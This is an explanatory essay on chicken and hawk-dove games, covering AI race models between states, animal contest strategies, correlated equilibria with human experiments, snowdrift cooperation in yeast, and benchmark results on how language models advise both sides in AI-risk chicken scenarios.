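Racing against a state that has paused gains 0.5 and costs pK in added danger. Joining a state that is already racing also gains 0.5, because it replaces certain defeat with an even chance of winning, but it costs (q − p)K. The game is chicken if the first step is worth taking and the second isn't:

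pK < 0.5 < (q − p)K.

This is possible only if q is more than twice p, so the second racer must add more danger than the first one did. That could happen if a lone racer would take time over safety tests but two rivals would skip them. If the danger comes mostly from the technology itself, one racer is enough to create it, so the second adds little.

In the mixed equilibrium of the chicken case, each state races two-thirds of the time. The overall chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent, and each state's expected payoff is 0.1, compared with 0.5 if both pause.

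The danger must also be shared. Suppose racing endangers only the state that does it, with the same probability p whatever the other state does. Racing then always adds 0.5 to that state's payoff and subtracts an expected pK. It is worthwhile against both of the other state's choices or against neither, so the game can't be chicken.

Opponents of a pause usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state should race whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

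Leonard Dung, who co-wrote that paper, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had challenged the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A smaller prize doesn't necessarily end the race, but it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. This happens in the last row of the example if winning is worth 0.6 and losing 0.4. Racing is still the better choice if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, the smaller prize no longer justifies the extra danger of joining in.

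*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the decisive advantage for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. If superintelligent AI could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Both arguments imply that p is already high when only one state races, as in the trust dilemma. The remedy is then to let each state verify that the other is holding back. This reasoning is weaker if AI improves military power gradually, because a rival would have less to fear from finishing second.

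Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state may be ahead of the other. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses prioritizes safety but may still win later. The costs and the size of the lead determine which of four "strategic worlds" the states are in. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leader pauses and the state behind it races.

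A larger advantage for the winner makes racing more attractive, as does greater certainty about what it takes to build the technology. Greater perceived harm from losing control favors a pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising, citing opinion polls and open letters from experts. The polls and letters are only indirect evidence of the views of the governments that would have to agree to a pause.

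None of the four worlds is an ordinary game of chicken, though Subversion comes closest. In Subversion, one side holds back while the other presses on, but the capability gap determines which side does which. The leader can hold back and still have a good chance of winning, while the state behind sees cutting corners on safety as its chance to catch up.

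## Settling who yields by role or shared signal

Male mule deer fight by crashing their antlers together, but neither attacks when the other turns away and exposes its side. The horns of Arabian oryx point so far backward that males must kneel to fight. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain such restraint because it seemed to go against natural selection. A male that fought to kill should win more mates, and so leave more offspring, than one that held back.

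The accepted explanation for restraint in animal fights was that all-out fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price replied that selection between groups is effective only in special circumstances, so restraint must also benefit the individual animal. Leimar and McNamara report in *Game theory in biology* (2023) that Price knew the Cold War literature on deterrence well and had a contract for a book about the Cold War, which he never finished.

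### Evolutionarily stable strategies

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace. Let E(X, Y) be the average payoff, in reproductive success, to an animal that plays X against an opponent that plays Y. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

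While strategy J is rare, almost every opponent plays strategy I, so J dies out if it does worse against I than I does against itself. If J does equally well against I, its numbers can drift upward by chance until animals playing J begin to meet each other. To stop J from spreading then, I has to do better against J than J does against itself.

In their simulation, Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the stable strategy was "Retaliator", which fights harmlessly unless its opponent turns dangerous and then fights back in earnest. Strictly speaking, it fails their own test of stability. Retaliators score 29 against each other, and a Mouse, which never fights in earnest, also scores 29 against a Retaliator. Two Mice score 29 each, which is no less than a Retaliator scores against a Mouse, so Mice can drift into the population. Once they exceed 7 percent, a strategy that occasionally tests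 its opponent with a dangerous move does better than Retaliator. Their main conclusion still holds, because a Hawk among Retaliators averages −18.1.

In the simpler hawk-dove game, the stable share of Hawks equals V/C, the chance of playing Hawk in the mixed equilibrium. If a share h of the population are Hawks, the average payoffs are

- Hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V
- Dove: (1 − h)V/2

Hawks and Doves earn the same average payoff when the share of Hawks, h, equals V/C. Suppose the prize V is worth 4 and an injury C costs 10. When two Hawks meet, they average −3 each. Two Doves average 2 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes 4 and leaves it nothing. The stable share of Hawks is 40 percent, where both types earn 1.2 on average. If Hawks rise to half the population, they earn 0.5 and Doves earn 1, so the share of Hawks falls. If Hawks drop to 30 percent, they earn 1.9 and Doves earn 1.4,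 so their share rises.

In a population of only Doves, each would earn 2, but a single Hawk among them would earn 4. Selection therefore limits fighting but does not produce the best outcome for the group.

The formula also means that the share of Hawks multiplied by the cost of an injury always equals the value of the prize. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* that this still holds when fighting ability evolves along with behavior, with animals starting fewer fights as fights become more dangerous.

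A figure of 40 percent Hawk can describe two different populations. In one, four animals in ten are always Hawks and the rest are always Doves. These proportions are stable, but neither strategy is evolutionarily stable by itself. In the other, every animal plays Hawk 40 percent of the time, and this mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable. Any alternative also earns 1.2 against it, so its stability depends on the second condition, that it does better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. The randomizing animal averages −1.2 against a Hawk, where another Hawk would average −3, and 2.8 against a Dove, where another Dove would get 2.

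Lin and Schank (2022), in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, simulated the first kind of population, with up to 10,000 animals that each inherited a fixed type. When any animal could meet any other, the share of Hawks settled at V/C if V/C was 90 percent or less. Above that, the few remaining Doves died out by chance, and the Hawks then fought each other to extinction.

### The ownership rule

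So far, nothing has distinguished the two animals. Suppose now that one of them always arrives first, that both can see which one did, and that arriving first affects neither an animal's strength nor the prize's value. Each animal can then follow a rule such as "fight if you are the owner, yield if you are the intruder", where the owner is the one that arrived first.

In a population that follows this rule, owners get 4 and intruders get 0, without fighting. If each animal is the owner half the time, it averages 2, compared with 1.2 in the mixture of Hawks and Doves. The table shows how a rare animal with a different strategy would do.

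| Strategy in a population of rule-followers | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight if owner, yield if intruder | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Always Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Yield if owner, fight if intruder | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

No alternative does as well as the rule, so the rule is evolutionarily stable. But the reverse rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is equally stable once everyone follows it, because the payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged. The model explains why some rule would persist but not why it should favor owners.

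The idea comes from Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith compared it to animals tossing a coin to decide the winner. He suspected that people cited the 1976 paper so often because field workers wanted to prove it wrong. They had worked hard to show that owners value a territory more than intruders do. He thought this was usually irrelevant, since ownership would settle the contest even if both valued the territory equally.

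One early field test used speckled wood butterflies, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Researchers netted an owner, waited for another male to occupy the patch and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time, however briefly it had been there. But Leimar and McNamara report that later work did not confirm this. When owners left of their own accord and another male moved in, the original owner usually won the patch back. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and were more likely to win.

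Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are better fighters or have more reason to fight. The tendency of owners to win across species supports this conclusion. If ownership were only a convention, we would expect some species to have settled on the reverse rule, in which owners yield to intruders. Maynard Smith's argument shows that ownership could settle a contest without any difference in strength or in the value of winning, but not that it often does.

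### When animals fight anyway

Some animals do fight to the death. Newly emerged honeybee queens kill each other, even though they are probably related, because only one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that hatch in the same fig also fight dangerously, and a comparison across species found that injuries were worse in species where fewer females emerge per fig.

Hawk-dove can model this with a lower payoff for yielding. The usual model gives a retreating animal 0 because it can try again later, but a queen that retreats has no other colony to inherit. If retreating is as bad as being injured, S falls to −10 in the example while fighting another Hawk still averages −3, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Maynard Smith and Price had already noted that equal penalties for retreat and injury would make Hawk the best strategy in their simulation. Leimar and McNamara argue that an animal's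 future prospects, more than the threat of retaliation, determine how dangerous its fights are.

In other fights, the animals differ in strength, and if both can tell which is stronger, the weaker one does better to leave. Funnel-web spiders vibrate a disputed web, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Maynard Smith mentions that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. Red deer have longer contests that begin with roaring, then progress to walking side by side and finally to locking antlers. Evenly matched deer are the most likely to lock antlers, because the earlier stages have not shown either one that it would lose.

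Signals of anger are easier to fake than signals of strength. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal could benefit from imitating uncontrollable rage, since the best reply to a real Hawk is to leave at once. If most animals faked rage, others would learn to call the bluff. An animal with a sign of madness that could not be faked would then have the advantage. They gave a possible example in musth, a periodic state in male elephants in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

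### Correlated equilibrium

People can create a signal on purpose. In 1974, Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which a rule uses a shared random source to send each player a private recommendation, and each player does best to follow theirs as long as the other does too. In the running example, a mediator could draw one of three equally likely cards.

| Card | Recommendation to A | Recommendation to B | Payoffs |
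|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stand firm | Yield | 7, 2 |
| 2 | Yield | Stand firm | 2, 7 |
| 3 | Yield | Yield | 6, 6 |

The mediator tells each player only their own recommendation. If A hears "stand firm", the card must be the first one, so B will yield. A gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If A hears "yield", the card is equally likely to be the second or the third. Yielding gives A an average of (2 + 6)/2 = 4, and standing firm gives (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. A obeys in both cases, and so does B. They never crash, and each averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5, more than the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium.

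The instructions must stay private. If A could see that the third card had come up, A would know that B was about to yield and would stand firm for 7 instead of 6. A player told to yield obeys because the other may have been told to stand firm. Adding more cards that tell both to yield raises the average payoff but reduces that risk. Such cards can make up at most half the deck, which gives an average payoff of 5.25. Beyond that, a player who hears "yield" does better to disobey.

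The ownership rule is also a correlated equilibrium, with the order of arrival as the random source. Its signal is public, because an animal that knows it is the owner knows the other is the intruder. A public signal can only select one of the two lopsided equilibria or, occasionally, the mixed one. That is enough in hawk-dove, where sharing the prize is worth no more in total than giving it to one side. In the running example, mutual yielding is worth 12 in total and a one-sided win only 9, so a coin toss between the lopsided equilibria gives each player 4.5 on average. This is slightly less than the mixed equilibrium gives them, but it removes the risk of a crash.

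### Do people follow the recommendations?

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested the idea on 192 people, mostly students, who played chicken for money with payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 0. Each person played 40 rounds against changing opponents and received recommendations in 20 of them. Players were told in the instructions how often each pair of recommendations would come up and that nobody had to follow them. The source of the recommendations differed between groups.

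| Source of recommendations | Payoff if everyone obeys | Share followed | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.39 |
| Coin toss: one yields, one stands firm | 6.00 | 67% | 5.65 |
| Aumann's three cards | 6.33 | 73% | 5.44 |
| As the coin toss, but 20% crashes | 4.80 | 54% | 5.18 |
| Both yield 80% of the time | 6.80 | 60% | 5.35 |

Following the last source's signals is not an equilibrium, because a player who hears "yield" can be fairly sure that the other has heard it too, and so gains by standing firm. The other three sources all give equilibria, including the one that sometimes signals both players to stand firm and crash.

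A correlated equilibrium changed people's choices much more clearly than their earnings. People followed the three cards more often than any other source. Had they ignored the cards and played the mixed equilibrium, their choices would have matched the recommendations 53 percent of the time. But they earned only 0.05 more than without a mediator, because both members of a pair obeyed in just 53 percent of cases. The coin toss did slightly better, but earnings did not differ statistically significantly between the four sources.

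Doubt about the other player may explain why people disobey a mediator's recommendations. Cason and Sharma, in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007), found that people resisted some recommendations in a hawk-dove game but followed them when playing against robots that always obeyed. They did so even when the robots' earnings went to other people, so dislike of unequal payoffs probably doesn't explain the resistance. Even with a mediator, each player had a reason to obey only if the other was going to, which is the circularity that troubled Aumann.

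### Cooperation in the snowdrift

In snowdrift, the counterparts of Hawks are shirkers, who leave the digging to others, and their share of the population is also stable. In the earlier numerical example, the population settles at two diggers for every shirker, and both types average 2.67. When shirkers are rare, they do well because almost everyone else digs. Diggers also do well when they are rare, since digging alone brings 2 and two shirkers who meet get nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperators do worse than defectors at any proportion and disappear.

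Cooperation therefore survives in snowdrift without punishment, kinship or repeated meetings, but not at the best level. If everyone dug, each would get 3.

In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators often do better when individuals interact only with their neighbors, because they can form compact clusters and mostly meet each other. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that the same arrangement often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. Lin and Schank describe the snowdrift clusters as thin filaments. The best reply to a neighbor who digs is to stop digging, so a solid block of cooperators tends to break up from within.

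Other kinds of structure can have the opposite effect. In Lin and Schank's own hawk-dove simulations, animals lived in groups that split in two when they reached a maximum size. With V/C at 50 percent and a maximum of 12 to 20 animals, only 10 to 12 percent were Hawks. Offspring stayed in their parents' group, so Doves presumably met other Doves more often than they would in a mixed population. When more of the young moved to other groups, the share of Hawks rose.

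A 2009 experiment by Jeff Gore and colleagues found a similar coexistence in yeast. Yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell with an enzyme, and about 99 percent of the resulting sugar drifts away to neighboring cells, so making the enzyme is a form of cooperation. A "cheater" strain that didn't make it could invade a population of cooperators, but over a wide range of conditions cooperators could also invade a population of cheaters. The 1 percent of the sugar that cooperators kept gave them an advantage when cheaters were common.

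Coexistence alone doesn't prove that organisms are playing snowdrift. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) show in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* that cooperators can survive even in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma if they grow faster than defectors for unrelated reasons. The yeast evidence is stronger than coexistence alone because Gore and colleagues could change the outcome by altering how much cooperation slowed growth or by adding glucose. Interpreting it still depends on separating the effects of the shared sugar from other differences in growth.

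### Language models and a mediator

*GT-HarmBench* includes 379 chicken scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalog of AI risks. Each of 15 language models advised both sides separately, without knowing what the other side would do. On average, the two choices gave the highest total payoff in 77% of scenarios, ranging from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

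The score is also less clear in chicken than in the other games. In 33 percent of the scenarios, one side conceding gives the same total as mutual restraint, so either outcome counts as a success. In another 6 percent, one side conceding is strictly better. A stricter measure counts only the payoff of the worse-off side, which favors mutual restraint. On that measure the average is still 0.77, but Qwen3 8B drops to 0.27 and Claude 4.5 Opus rises to 0.97.

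The benchmark also tested whether additions to the prompt could improve the results of six of the models. Two of the additions made results in chicken much worse. Crashes rose from 6 to 26 percent when a message told each side that the other intended to yield, and to 38 percent when the prompt described a binding contract to yield. Standing firm is the right reply to an opponent who is certain to yield, but both sides received the same assurance and nothing in the prompt gave them different roles, so a more convincing promise led to more crashes.

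A trusted mediator had the best results overall, raising the average score across the benchmark's six types of game by 0.31, from a baseline of 0.62. That average doesn't show how much the mediator helped in chicken. Unlike Aumann's mediator, it drew no cards. In chicken, it privately advised each side to show restraint, and called mutual restraint the best balance between the organization's interests and the stability of the system.

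The models may have followed this advice because it came from an expert or sounded responsible, but following it isn't an equilibrium, because a side that knew the mediator always told both to yield would gain by standing firm. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment got similar advice when the recommendations told both players to yield 80 percent of the time. They could see how others responded over 20 rounds, and in the last five they followed only 51 percent of the recommendations.
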